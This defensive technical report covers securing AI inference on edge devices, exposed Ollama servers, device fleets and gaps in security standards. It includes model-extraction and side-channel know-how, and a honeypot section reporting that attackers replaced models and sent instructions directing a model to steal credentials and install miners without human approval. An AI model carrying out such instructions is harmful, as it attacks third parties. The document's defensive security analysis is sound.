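| Encrypted weights | Copying the model from storage | Reading memory after decryption | Time to decrypt the model when it loads |
| Hardware-held keys | Copying the key with software | Using the key on a compromised device | Setting up keys in the factory |
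| Whole model in a device TEE | Reading weights from the main operating system | Physical signals and faults, depending on the chip | Little secure memory, often no accelerator |
| Part of the model in a TEE | Copying the protected part | Rebuilding it from the exposed part | Delays when data enters and leaves the TEE |
| Masking | Simple power and electromagnetic analysis | Analysis that combines several signals, and any attack on files or memory | At least twice as many multiplications |
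| Tamper detection | Opening the case unnoticed | Attacks through a port or from outside the case | Extra parts and false alarms |

The other defences depend on **secure boot**, which checks that the device is running the right software. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes how a boot ROM inside the chip of a Jetson device checks the next program's signature against keys in write-once fuses. Each program then checks the one after it.

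A mistake anywhere in this chain can undo the protection. ONEKEY's *Security Advisory* describes how its researchers inserted commands into one of NVIDIA's approved start-up scripts, gained root access and recovered the key to the encrypted disk. NVIDIA has patched the flaw. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24153* (March 2026) lists another Jetson flaw, in which a service that handles disk keys stayed available when it should have been turned off. An attacker needs physical access to exploit it, but it is normal to assume attackers have that access to an edge device.

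A device's trusted execution environment (TEE) separates sensitive software from the main operating system. NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* describes one for the Jetson Orin with its own area of memory. It runs on the CPU, so it suits key handling, but a model that needs the GPU has to run outside it. Tesla's design avoids this problem by giving the AI accelerator its own protected memory.

*Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) states that small devices have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory. Even a tiny model with 250,000 one-byte weights needs about 250 KB. A device can load the model in pieces, which slows inference, or run only part of the model inside the TEE.

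The part of a model that **partial protection** leaves outside the TEE is often useful on its own, contrary to what the approach assumes. *Amulet* (2025) warns that this exposed part contains some of what the model learned. An attacker can copy it and train replacements for the missing layers, as Qaiss and colleagues did after their partial extraction. Some designs disguise the weights outside the TEE, but *Amulet* cites GroupCover, a study that describes how a similarity search can be used to attack such disguises.

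TensorShield tries to identify the parts of a model that matter most and protects only those. This should be faster than running the whole model in the TEE, but a developer should measure how much slower it is than the unprotected model. To test the protection, the developer can give colleagues the exposed part of the model and a public model, and see how much data they need to match the original's accuracy.

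**Masking** splits each secret number into random parts so that no single calculation reveals it. To multiply an input of 3 by a weight of 7, the chip could split the weight into 52 and −45, compute 156 and −135, and add them to get 21. It chooses a new split each time. This doubles the multiplications, and masking can add even more work to other operations, so a team designing a battery-powered device should measure the energy per answer with masking on and off. The chip can also randomize the order of calculations, which makes the recordings harder to line up.

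**Tamper detection** can erase the keys when somebody opens the case. This would hinder the attacks on the Edge TPU and the Tesla computer, which involved removing parts, but it would not stop an attack through a USB port, like the one on the Tegra X2. Metal shielding blocks listening from a distance, but an attacker who owns the device can remove it.

### When an attack pays

Suppose a company sells 50,000 security cameras that all run the same model. A competitor would have to spend $300,000 to train an equivalent model. Extracting the key from the first camera costs $20,000 for equipment, labour and ruined cameras. Each further extraction costs $500, mostly for opening the camera and connecting the equipment. A criminal could get about $50 for the recordings on an average stolen camera.

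The company can give each camera its own key or use one key for all of them. With a shared key, the attacker needs only about $1 of labour to copy and decrypt each further camera's storage.

| What the attacker wants | Value | Cost with separate keys | Cost with a shared key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current model | $300,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Recordings from 1,000 stolen cameras | $50,000 | About $520,000 | About $21,000 |
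| The next version of the model, after the company cuts off the compromised camera | Depends on the improvement | $500 | Almost nothing |

Giving each camera its own key makes the recordings unprofitable to steal, but it does not protect the current model, which an attacker can get by breaking into any one camera. With a shared key, an attacker stealing recordings makes a profit after about 410 cameras, and if somebody publishes the key, other thieves avoid the initial $20,000 cost.

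Separate keys also let the company stop sending new models to a camera it knows is compromised. With a shared key, it would have to replace the key on all 50,000 cameras and could not use the old key to send the new one securely. To find a compromised camera, the company can give each copy of the model a different watermark, a hidden change that identifies that copy.

The company should therefore pay for separate keys, which might cost $10,000 to set up. Chips with masking would add $10 to each camera, or $500,000 in total, which is more than the model is worth. If the model were worth $20 million, these chips might be a good investment, though the company would first have to block the cheaper routes of attack. It could also keep the most valuable part of the model on its own servers, if the camera can tolerate the delay and has a reliable connection.

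### How fleets end up sharing a key

Devices often share a key by accident. If the owner of a Jetson Orin has not set a key in its fuses, NVIDIA's software uses a built-in key meant for testing. ONEKEY warns that relying on this default lets an attacker replace the device's encrypted store of keys and settings. In March 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2026-24148* (2026) described another Jetson flaw, an insecure default that could expose encrypted data on every device with the same machine ID. The entry recorded no known exploitation as of 1 April.

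Devices can also have different keys that all depend on the same secret. NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption Concepts* explains that a Jetson calculates its disk key from the chip's ID and a stored secret. If the manufacturer puts the same secret in every device, an attacker who extracts it can combine it with the chip IDs, which are not meant to be secret, to calculate every device's disk key. Each device therefore needs its own random secret.

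Keys can also leak at the factory. NVIDIA's *Encrypting the Rootfs* tells manufacturers to generate keys and encrypted disk images on a secure computer with a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys, so that the production line never handles exposed keys.

### Testing a finished product

A manufacturer should test devices from normal production, because development boards often have protections turned off.

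1. Unpack the app or firmware and search for model files. None should be readable.
2. Swap the encrypted storage of two devices. If either device can open the other's storage, they share a key. If neither can, check the factory's records to confirm that the secrets behind the keys are also different.
3. Try to start the device with unsigned software, and then with an old signed version that has a known flaw. It should refuse both.
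4. Read the chip's security settings. The manufacturer's own key should be in place and the debugging ports closed.
5. Run the model and search the memory that the main operating system can read for a known sequence of weights. If the design promises to hide them, the search should find nothing.
6. For a valuable model, hire a laboratory to try voltage faults and to check for leakage. A common check compares two groups of recordings, such as one with a fixed weight and one with random weights. Researchers usually treat a t-statistic, which measures the difference between the groups relative to the noise, as evidence of a leak if it is above 4.5 or below −4.5.

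## Running remote inference servers and device fleets

An attacker doesn't need physical access to an edge device if its owner has left it open to the internet. This often happens to model servers that somebody sets up in an office, branch or home and then forgets. A company with thousands of devices, by contrast, may know how to secure each one but lose track of which ones still work, what they are running and who has them.

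### How many model servers are exposed

Most of the public scans look for Ollama, a program for running models locally. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but it has no login. If the owner changes one setting to share it with other machines, anyone who can reach the server can use, copy, delete or add models.

*Silent Brothers* (January 2026), a joint project by SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, reports the largest measured count, with 7.23 million sightings of Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Censys's *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted the hosts visible on a single day, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) is based on a continuous scan. The most recent figures come from a scan by the security company Rapid7 on 10 November 2026, reported in Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

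| Scan | What it counted | Ollama hosts |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Every host seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Censys, September 2025 | Hosts on one day | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| LeakIX, February 2026 | Servers with no authentication | 12,269 |
| Rapid7, November 2026 (from Cornelißen) | Open servers in one scan | 7,675 |

Much of the gap comes from how hosts were counted. In the SentinelLABS data, 36% of hosts appeared only once, while 13% accounted for nearly 76% of sightings. A home server whose internet address changes may also be counted several times. Censys halved its figure by removing hosts that offered more than 45 services, because many of these were probably honeypots (decoys that researchers set up to study attackers).

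The lower recent counts therefore don't show that owners are closing their servers. Exposure of AI software in general is growing. Censys (2026) found at least one of 43 AI tools at more than 294,000 internet addresses, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Mysterium VPN's researchers found a login on only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, according to Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*.

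The hosts that stay online matter most to an attacker. SentinelLABS describes a core of about 23,000 such hosts, including 5,000 capable servers that were online 87% of the time on average. Over half of all the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections, so there may be no security team to warn.

About 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk. This label means only that a model can write a request to use a tool, such as a file search. Ollama returns the request as text and a separate program has to carry it out, so the figure doesn't show how many servers would give a stranger access to files or other systems.

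### Exposed and compromised servers

An open port is weak evidence of an exposed inference server. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) counts a server as exposed only if there is evidence of both the application and a model. Even then, the server may not respond to a stranger's requests. Censys sent two harmless questions to its 10,600 hosts, and only about 1,500 answered at least one. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports a higher response rate, with replies to 57% of a sample of 384 requests for text.

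Rapid7 looked for evidence that strangers had already used the servers. When somebody tells an Ollama server to download or create a model, the model's name appears in a list that anyone can read. Rapid7 found suspicious names on 4,209 of its 7,675 servers, or 54.8%. Many of these names were simple markers. On 1,817 servers, at least one model came from a bare IP address, whose owner can learn from the download that the server obeys commands and can make outside connections.

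These names show that strangers changed something on the server. On 55 servers, the names contained encoded paths to password files and other secrets, which resembles an attack that Ollama blocked in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 didn't know which versions the servers were running. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* notes that the scan only read data and did not establish that any theft succeeded. Rapid7 still advises owners to treat an unexplained name as a sign of compromise, which is sensible because a visitor who could add a model could have done other things too. Visitors can also delete their entries, so a list without unexplained names doesn't prove that a server is safe.

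### What strangers do with open servers

Decoy servers give a better idea of what visitors want. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 fake model servers that received their first malicious request within five hours. Over four weeks, they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests were only checks of which models and versions were there, and visitors from about 6% of the addresses asked a model to generate something. Visitors from 342 addresses tried to tamper with models or administrative settings. Some tried to replace the model, which would let them choose the answers that the owner's programs act on.

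Other visitors use the model to attack somebody else. Symantec's decoy received the full instructions of a program that told the model to find targets, steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that another request, a day later, carried a mining script that seems to have been written for camera servers. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar tool that ran on an open Ollama server in June, though all its targets were on private practice networks. The owner of such a server would notice little more than a heavy load.

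Strangers may also be able to spend the owner's money. About 79% of the servers in Rapid7's scan listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed in to Ollama, anyone who can reach the server could use the owner's account. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it couldn't tell how many owners had signed in.

### Securing an office or home server

If only one computer needs the model, the owner should keep Ollama's default setting. If colleagues need it too, they should connect through a private network (VPN) or a proxy that checks their login. Cornelißen points out that Ollama's Docker example opens the port to other machines, and that Docker's traffic bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall. Docker users can keep the port local by writing it as `127.0.0.1:11434:11434`.

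A server that only the office network can reach still needs a login. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that NemoClaw exposed Ollama without a login on Windows computers, and that a malicious web page could have reached it through a visitor's browser. The technique, DNS rebinding, makes the attacker's domain name point first to the attacker's site and then to an address on the victim's network, so the browser treats the two as one site. A login or a proxy that rejects requests for unfamiliar domain names prevents this.

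The owner can check whether a server is open to the internet by requesting its model list over a phone's mobile connection. A reply means the server is open. No reply doesn't prove that it is closed, because it may still be reachable over IPv6, through a tunnel or on another port, and Censys found over a quarter of Ollama hosts on a port other than the usual one. The owner should then compare the server's model list with the models the team installed. If nobody can explain an entry, the safest response is to disconnect the server, save its logs and model list, replace every credential it could read and rebuild it.

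### From enrolment to disposal

Nobody can check thousands of cameras, tills or vehicles by hand, so the operator needs a process that follows each device from the factory to disposal.

The manufacturer gives each device a unique identity by storing a private key in protected hardware and recording the matching public key with the serial number. When the device first connects, the fleet server sends it a random number, the device signs the number, and the server checks the signature. The server also checks that the operator bought this device, since another customer's device has a genuine key too. It then issues a certificate that lasts, for example, 30 days.

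An enrolled device should be able to reach only what it needs. A camera may need an update server, a time server and the system that receives its results, but it rarely needs to contact other cameras or accept connections from the internet. Mobile connections are easy to overlook. Censys found that about 70% of exposed hosts running industrial control systems were on consumer and mobile networks, a share that had barely changed in two and a half years. Operators can ask their mobile carrier for a private network.

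Devices should accept only signed updates. Old versions still have valid signatures, so each device blocks them by storing in hardware a minimum version number that can only increase. The device should keep the previous version in a second storage slot and raise the minimum only after the new version has run successfully. Otherwise, a failed update could leave the device with no version it is allowed to start. The same rules should cover model files.

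Attackers can also target the updater. In May 2026, *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) advised Windows users to turn off Ollama's automatic updates because the updater had an unpatched flaw. Those users then had to install updates themselves.

Each device should send a signed health report with its software and model versions, its last update attempt and any failed start-up checks. The report doesn't need to include prompts or images. A compromised device can send a false report, so the operator should use hardware attestation where the device supports it.

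If a device is stolen, the operator revokes its certificate and cancels any keys it holds for other services. To retire a device, the operator deletes the keys that encrypt its storage, removes its identity from the fleet server and confirms that the device can no longer connect. If the device won't start, somebody has to destroy the storage.

### What fails after weeks offline

| What the device depends on | What can go wrong | Remedy |
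|---|---|---|
| A 30-day certificate | It expires, and the device can't log in to renew it | Let the factory key request a new certificate through a restricted server |
| An accurate clock | The device rejects valid certificates or accepts expired ones | Fit a battery-backed clock and fetch signed time first |
| The key that verifies updates | The operator has replaced the key, so the device rejects every new update | Keep a chain of key changes, each signed with the previous key |
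| A list of revoked devices | The device still trusts a stolen one | Fetch the list before contacting other devices |
| Remote deletion | A stolen device never receives the command | Make the right to decrypt the model expire |
| Space for logs | New entries overwrite evidence of an attack | Store security events separately and send them first |

An expiring right to decrypt the model can also lock out honest users. With a limit of 30 days, a thief who keeps the device offline loses access to the model after a month, but so does the crew of a research ship that is offline for a six-week voyage. The limit should be longer than the longest normal absence. It works only if the thief can't turn back the clock, and it doesn't help once somebody has extracted the key.

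A 4 GB model takes almost nine hours to download at one megabit per second. A device that connects for half an hour a day would need 18 days, and would never finish if it had to restart the download each time it connected. Interrupted updates should therefore resume where they stopped, and operators should send small security fixes before new models.

### Sending hard requests to a data centre

Many devices answer simple requests themselves and send hard ones to a larger model in a data centre. Local inference keeps the data on the device and works without a connection. The larger model gives better answers, and hosting it in a data centre protects its weights from theft, but the prompt has to leave the device.

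An attacker can try to force requests out to a data centre or keep them on the local model. Suppose a clinic's assistant handles 2,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them, or 100, to the data centre. If the local model crashes and the software sends everything out, that number rises to 2,000, so somebody who can read prompts at the data centre has a reason to crash the local model. Cutting the network sends every request to the smaller local model, so if the only filter for dangerous requests is in the data centre, a user can avoid it by disconnecting the network.

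The number of prompts sent out matters because outsiders can obtain and use the information in them. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing traceable web addresses and credentials between July and November 2026, and that outsiders later used some of those addresses and credentials. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) add in *Cybersecurity Monday* that Dragos found providers that did not honour "zero data retention", a promise not to keep prompts.

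The software should therefore check how sensitive a request is before considering how hard it is. The clinic could keep anything about a patient on the device, and show an error if the local model fails. It could let the device send out up to perhaps 200 other requests a day, and raise an alarm when the device reaches that limit. Each device should use its own credential for the data centre, so that a thief who extracts one can't use up the whole fleet's quota. Ollama users should check model names, because cloud models appear in the same list as local ones. Setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` turns the cloud models off.

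### Edge sites with several tenants

Telecom operators can rent out small servers close to their users, for example in a telephone exchange or beside a mobile mast. The rules for separating tenants in a data centre still apply, but these sites have less spare hardware and weaker physical security.

Suppose a site has two servers, one for a hospital and one for a retailer. If one fails, the operator can put both tenants on the other, move a tenant to another site or stop one of the services. Automatic scheduling software might put both tenants on the same server, undoing the separation that the hospital pays for. The contract should therefore specify who may share hardware in an emergency, which sites may take over and when the service should stop instead.

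The operator's own network software may also run at the site. It should have a separate server, because a tenant who escaped from a virtual machine could otherwise interfere with phone service. Management traffic needs reserved bandwidth or its own connection so that one busy tenant can't block updates and alarms for everybody.

Technicians from several companies may have access to a remote site, and confidential computing does not stop someone who can attach equipment to a server's memory. Tenants should keep their most valuable weights and long-term keys in a data centre, and send the site only keys that expire quickly. Cleaning a server between tenants is also harder when nobody is on site to fix a failed firmware installation. If an installation fails, the operator should keep the server out of service until a technician can visit.

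### A patch-exposure example

Rapid7 reports that attackers exploit high-severity flaws in an average of three days. Suppose a company has 10,000 devices, and 80% of them are online when a serious flaw becomes public. The company tests the update for two days, then updates 2,000 devices at the end of each day. Attacks begin on day 4.

By then 6,000 online devices are still vulnerable. The number falls to 4,000 on day 5 and 2,000 on day 6, for a total of 12,000 device-days of exposure. The 2,000 offline devices are safe from internet attacks until they reconnect. If 100 return each day from day 4, and each spends a day on the network before updating, they add another 2,000 device-days.

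| Change to the plan | Device-days of exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 14,000 |
| Isolate returning devices until they update | 12,000 |
| Test for one day instead of two | 8,000 |
| Update 4,000 devices a day instead of 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Block the vulnerable feature in the network before day 4 | 0 |

A faster rollout also spreads a faulty update faster, so blocking the feature first is usually better if the devices can work without it. At the end of day 6, 83% of the fleet is patched, but a dashboard that counts only the devices that were online at the start would show 100%. The last device updates on day 23.

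The company could also lose patching time before a flaw is made public. Ollama released a fix for a serious memory leak on 25 February 2026, but researchers did not disclose the flaw until 5 May, according to NewMaxx. Anyone who updated only in response to security notices ran the vulnerable version for 69 days after the fix was released.

### Signs that a fleet is out of control

At least once a week, the operator should compare its inventory with the devices that connect. Shadowserver's *Device Identification Report* (2021) can help organisations find forgotten equipment, because it lists the devices that daily scans detect on their networks. It covers only devices visible from the internet and doesn't assess whether they are vulnerable.

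The alarm for a silent device should depend on that device's usual reporting pattern. A delivery van that reports every night deserves attention after three days of silence, while a sensor on a remote pipeline may normally be silent for a month.

| Sign | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A device that isn't in the inventory | An unofficial purchase or an intruder | Isolate it and find its owner |
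| One identity in two places at once | A copied key | Revoke the identity and inspect the original device |
| Reports missing for longer than usual | Theft, a fault or a blocked connection | Contact the site and set a date for revocation |
| Old model versions long after a release | Failed downloads or a rollback | Check the update logs and the minimum version |
| A retired device that reconnects | Incomplete disposal or resale | Block it and check how the company disposed of that batch |
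| A sudden rise in requests to the data centre | A crashed local model or a stolen credential | Limit the device's quota and check its health report |
| A growing share of devices with an unknown status | The operator has lost control of the inventory | Stop adding devices until staff have traced the missing ones |

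## Writing the missing controls into cybersecurity standards

Few customers can test a provider's servers themselves, so most rely on an assessor, who checks the provider against a published list of security controls, the specific safeguards that a standard requires. If the list omits cached prompts or network card firmware, a provider can pass without protecting either.

### General controls, overlays, standards and laws

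The best-known list in the United States is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and usually called SP 800-53. Its controls are meant to suit any system. One of them, SC-4, is to prevent unintended transfers of information through shared resources.

An overlay adapts general controls to a particular setting by selecting the relevant ones, adding guidance and filling in values such as how often to scan for flaws. In its draft overlay for supercomputers, *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (May 2025), NIST added a sentence to control SC-4 telling operators to clear a user's data from a GPU before the next user gets it.

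A technical standard sets requirements that testers can measure a product or process against. ETSI EN 303 645, a European standard for consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers, has a companion document that describes how to test each requirement.

NIST states that its AI overlays are voluntary, but a law or contract can make voluntary wording binding by referring to it. Security assessments of US defence contractors already include a version of SC-4. Truyo's *SC.L2-3.13.4* reproduces the text, which lists registers, cache memory and main memory as shared resources. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* reports that the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 also orders a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys.

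### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST began the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project in 2025. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order required federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, earlier documents keep their old wording.

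The project is late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) issued an annotated outline that moved the draft's target date to the third quarter, which ended in June. In October, that outline was still the newest technical text on the project's page. NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

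NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the project's five proposed use cases. None of the descriptions mentions that tenants may share an accelerator or that an attacker may be able to take a device apart.

| Proposed use case | Closest link to shared or edge inference |
|---|---|
| Adapting and using generative AI | A company's assistant may run on a provider's shared serving engine |
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | One example predicts equipment failures from sensor data, with the model on the company's premises or in a cloud |
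| Using a single AI agent | The agent may act on answers that an intruder has altered |
| Using several AI agents | The agents may share an engine and its cache |
| Security controls for AI developers | The developer has to protect the model weights |

The first four use cases are written for organisations that use AI. A company that serves models to hundreds of them has different decisions to make, such as which customers may share a cache. NIST says organisations can combine its overlays, so a separate overlay for inference infrastructure could support all five use cases.

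The January outline of controls that NIST might include in the predictive AI overlay has process isolation (SC-39) and component authenticity (SR-11), but not shared resources (SC-4), covert channels (SC-31), media sanitisation (MP-6) or tamper resistance (SR-9). NIST calls the list incomplete and assumes that organisations already apply the moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for systems where a breach would cause serious but not catastrophic harm. That baseline includes SC-4 and MP-6, so their absence from the list means only that NIST has not yet proposed AI-specific guidance for them. SC-31 is in no baseline and SR-9 is only in the high one, so following the outline would not require an organisation to apply either.

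NIST's supercomputer overlay comes closer to addressing the problem. In the presentation *NIST HPC Security Working Group*, Guo (2024) listed the exploitation of multi-tenancy, including side channels and data leakage, as a major threat. The draft overlay a year later had a heading for shared GPUs and accelerators, but the only text under it was the sentence about clearing data. The final version, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), tailors 60 controls, the same number as the draft. The overlay assumes that a scheduler assigns computers to each user's job, whereas a serving engine can process many users' requests in one batch.

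NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile to help managers decide which security outcomes to prioritise. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Its recommendations are deliberately technology-neutral, so a rule about InfiniBand keys would not belong in it.

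### International standards and EU law

ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover design to disposal and address infrastructure and suppliers in general terms. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on threats to AI systems, such as poisoned training data and stolen models. Both could list shared inference as a threat and leave test methods to a more specialised document.

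Device standards already contain much of what edge inference needs. EN 303 645 bans universal default passwords, requires secure updates, and requires certain keys to be unique to each device. IEC 62443-4-2, the part on components in a series for industrial control systems, covers tampering, start-up checks, updates and data left in shared memory. An assessor could apply these requirements to a factory camera today. But neither standard treats model weights as a separate asset, so a camera could meet both while leaving its decrypted weights readable in memory.

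The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, including AI cameras and commercial software that divides servers. Manufacturers must ship products with secure default settings and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report any actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours of learning of it. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

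Renting out GPU time is a service, so it generally falls outside this law. But a hosted model can count as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it for one of its functions. A camera that sends difficult images to its manufacturer's data centre might therefore bring that data centre into scope.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, to resist attempts to alter their use, output or performance. This duty was due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Commission proposed a delay in late 2025, so operators should confirm which date applies to them. Separately, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure.

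A provider can't tell from the word "adequately" whether it may share a GPU. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. If the Commission lists a standard for one of these laws, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The wording of a listed standard can therefore affect engineers more than the law itself does.

### Missing rules and missing tests

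Some of the six controls already require the right result but have no test for accelerators. Others leave part of the problem uncovered.

| Control | What it covers | In the moderate baseline | Problem for inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-4, shared resources | Information that one user's work leaves for the next user | Yes | No test for GPU memory or the KV cache |
| SC-31, covert channels | Finding possible covert channels and estimating their capacity | No | The basic control sets no limit on capacity |
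| SC-39, process isolation | A separate execution domain for each process | Yes | One engine process may serve every tenant |
| MP-6, media sanitisation | Erasing storage before disposal or reuse | Yes | No test for the storage on a DPU |
| SR-9, tamper resistance | A programme to protect against tampering | No | No specific attack that a device must withstand |
| SR-11, component authenticity | Keeping out counterfeit parts and reporting them | Yes | No check designed for accelerators |

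There is a gap between SC-4 and SC-31. The guidance in CSF Tools' *SC-4* excludes covert channels and traces of nominally deleted data. CSF Tools' *SC-31* calls for a search for covert channels, which need two cooperating programs. A tenant who times another tenant's cache hits has no accomplice and reads no leftover data, so neither control clearly applies. SC-4's main sentence is broad enough to include such a leak, but an assessor who follows the guidance would look only for leftover data.

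Another gap lies inside the serving engine. graphgrc's *NIST 800-53v5* explains that SC-39 keeps processes apart by giving each its own address space. A faulty engine could meet that requirement and still send one user's reply to another, because the same process handles both requests. General access controls forbid this, but they don't require assessors to check for it within a batch.

A third gap is that SP 800-53's optional control for checking a device's configuration by attestation doesn't require proof that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine. The TEE.fail attack exploited the lack of such proof.

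For Rowhammer, by contrast, the standards mainly need a test, because SC-39 already requires that one process can't modify another's running code, which GPUBreach did by flipping bits. They don't need new rules for leaks through packet sizes and radio signals either. An optional part of SC-8 calls for hiding communication patterns, and PE-19 covers electromagnetic leaks. Neither is in a baseline, so organizations have to select them.

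SR-9 is too easy to satisfy. In grokify's *SR*, the assessment objective is that the organisation has implemented a tamper protection programme, and the evidence includes its policies and plans. FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, adds a requirement, but Cloudaware's *SR-9 Tamper Resistance and Detection (H)* shows that it concerns the authenticity of software and patches, so it would do little to stop someone from physically modifying the hardware. SR-11 is easier to fix. CSF Tools' *SR-11* calls for a way to detect counterfeit parts, and attestation provides one for recent NVIDIA server GPUs.

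### Turning a vague control into a test

Nobody can test SC-4 as NIST wrote it, because the control names neither a particular resource nor a result that counts as failure. The sentence in the supercomputer draft is more specific, but it still leaves room for argument:

- "Cleared" could mean only that the driver has marked the memory as free, which leaves the data in place.
- "The accelerator" could mean only its large main memory, and not the small local memory that leaked in LeftoverLocals.
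- "The next user" could be the next customer to rent the card or the next program to take a turn on it.

The last distinction affects how much time is spent overwriting memory. Overwriting 80 GB at 2 TB per second takes 0.04 seconds, which hardly matters when a card goes to a new customer. When tenants take turns every few milliseconds, overwriting all of it at each switch would be far too slow and would erase data that they need for their next turn. The requirement should therefore treat the two kinds of memory differently.

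The operator can choose how to clear them, but the assessor should test the result.

NIST's January outline proposes a standard layout for each control in an overlay. A rewritten SC-4 could fill it in as follows.

| Field | Proposed entry |
|---|---|
| Control | SC-4, Information in Shared System Resources |
| In the moderate baseline | Yes |
| Stage of the AI life cycle | Model deployment and maintenance |
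| Assumption | Two test accounts can use the same accelerator, one after the other |
| Requirement | The operator shall ensure that main memory is overwritten before another tenant can read it, and that local memory and registers are cleared whenever a core switches tenants. An accelerator that fails to clear its memory shall stay out of service. |
| Values to set | At least 300 trials for each combination of GPU model and driver version, repeated after every driver or firmware update |
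| Test | Account A fills the memory with a random 16-byte value, confirms that its search program can find the value, and exits. Account B then claims all the memory it can and searches for the same value. In half the trials, A's program crashes instead of exiting normally. |
| Pass | Account B never finds the value |
| Evidence | A signed log with the GPU's serial number, software versions, dates and results |

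A four-byte value would appear by chance about five times in 80 GB of random data, which could make a safe card fail the test. A 16-byte value would almost never appear by chance. Account A's own search shows that the test can detect a leak. If the trials are independent, 300 clean ones give 95% confidence that clearing fails less than 1% of the time, while 20 would rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

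### Ten proposed controls

The controls below are this report's own proposals, and no standards body has adopted them. "Refines" gives the closest existing controls in SP 800-53.

| Control | Setting | Refines | Requirement | Test | Acceptable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache scope | Engines that serve several tenants | SC-4, AC-4 | The gateway sets a separate cache salt for each tenant and discards any salt from the client | Account B sends text that A has cached, first normally and then with A's salt; B reuses none of A's tokens | Cached-token counts from 50 trials and the gateway's settings |
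| GPU sharing | GPUs that several tenants could use | SC-39, SC-31 | The operator records which tenants may share a GPU and in which mode; tenants with confidential data get a whole GPU | Start two confidential test tenants, then shut down a server; the scheduler never puts both on one GPU | Scheduler rules, placement logs and a yearly review of published leaks |
| Memory clearing | Accelerators that change tenants | SC-4, MP-6 | The operator clears main memory before reassigning it, and local memory at every change of tenant | Account B searches for a random value that A left behind | Signed results for each GPU model and driver version |
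| ECC and error response | GPUs with GDDR memory | SC-39, SI-4 | ECC is on, the operator monitors corrected errors, and hostile tenants never share a card model with known bit flips | Try to turn ECC off from a tenant's account; replay a recorded error and check that an alarm sounds | Settings at each change of tenant, error counts and alarm records |
| Fabric keys | InfiniBand clusters | AC-4, SC-7 | Tenants are limited members of the default partition, and each device has its own management key | Run discovery tools from a tenant's server, then change its hardware identifier; no other tenant appears, and the port shuts down | Partition tables and subnet manager logs |
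| DPU reset | Servers that pass from one tenant to another | MP-6, SI-7 | The operator reinstalls DPU and BMC firmware between tenants and blocks changes from the host | Leave a harmless marker on the DPU and run the reset; the marker is gone, and a root user on the server can't reach RShim | Dated firmware hashes for each serial number |
| Attestation binding | Confidential computing services | IA-3, SC-12 | The key service accepts only fresh reports from a listed pair of CPU and GPU | Submit an old report, a GPU report from another machine and a report from an unlisted CPU; the service refuses all three | The list of pairs, the verifier's rules and its refusal logs |
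| Model admission | All production servers | SR-4, SI-7 | Servers load only files that the operator has approved and signed | Change one byte in copies of the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template; the server refuses each copy | Bill of materials, file hashes and refusal logs |
| Device keys | Fleets of edge devices | SC-12, SR-9 | Each device has its own random secret in protected hardware, and no device uses a test key | Swap the encrypted storage of two production devices; neither can open it | Factory records and results from randomly chosen devices |
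| Offline updates | Devices that may lose their connection | SI-2, SI-7 | Devices accept only signed updates above a minimum version, and can recover after the longest expected absence | Keep a device offline for that long with its clock wrong; it reconnects, updates before it gets full network access, and refuses an old signed version | Test logs and update records for returning devices |

Some of these tests prove more than others. The cache test measures the leak it is meant to prevent. The GPU-sharing test checks only that the scheduler follows its rules, so somebody still has to decide whether the rules are safe. The attestation test would stop an operator from using a GPU report from an unlisted machine, but not from misusing a listed pair it can physically open.

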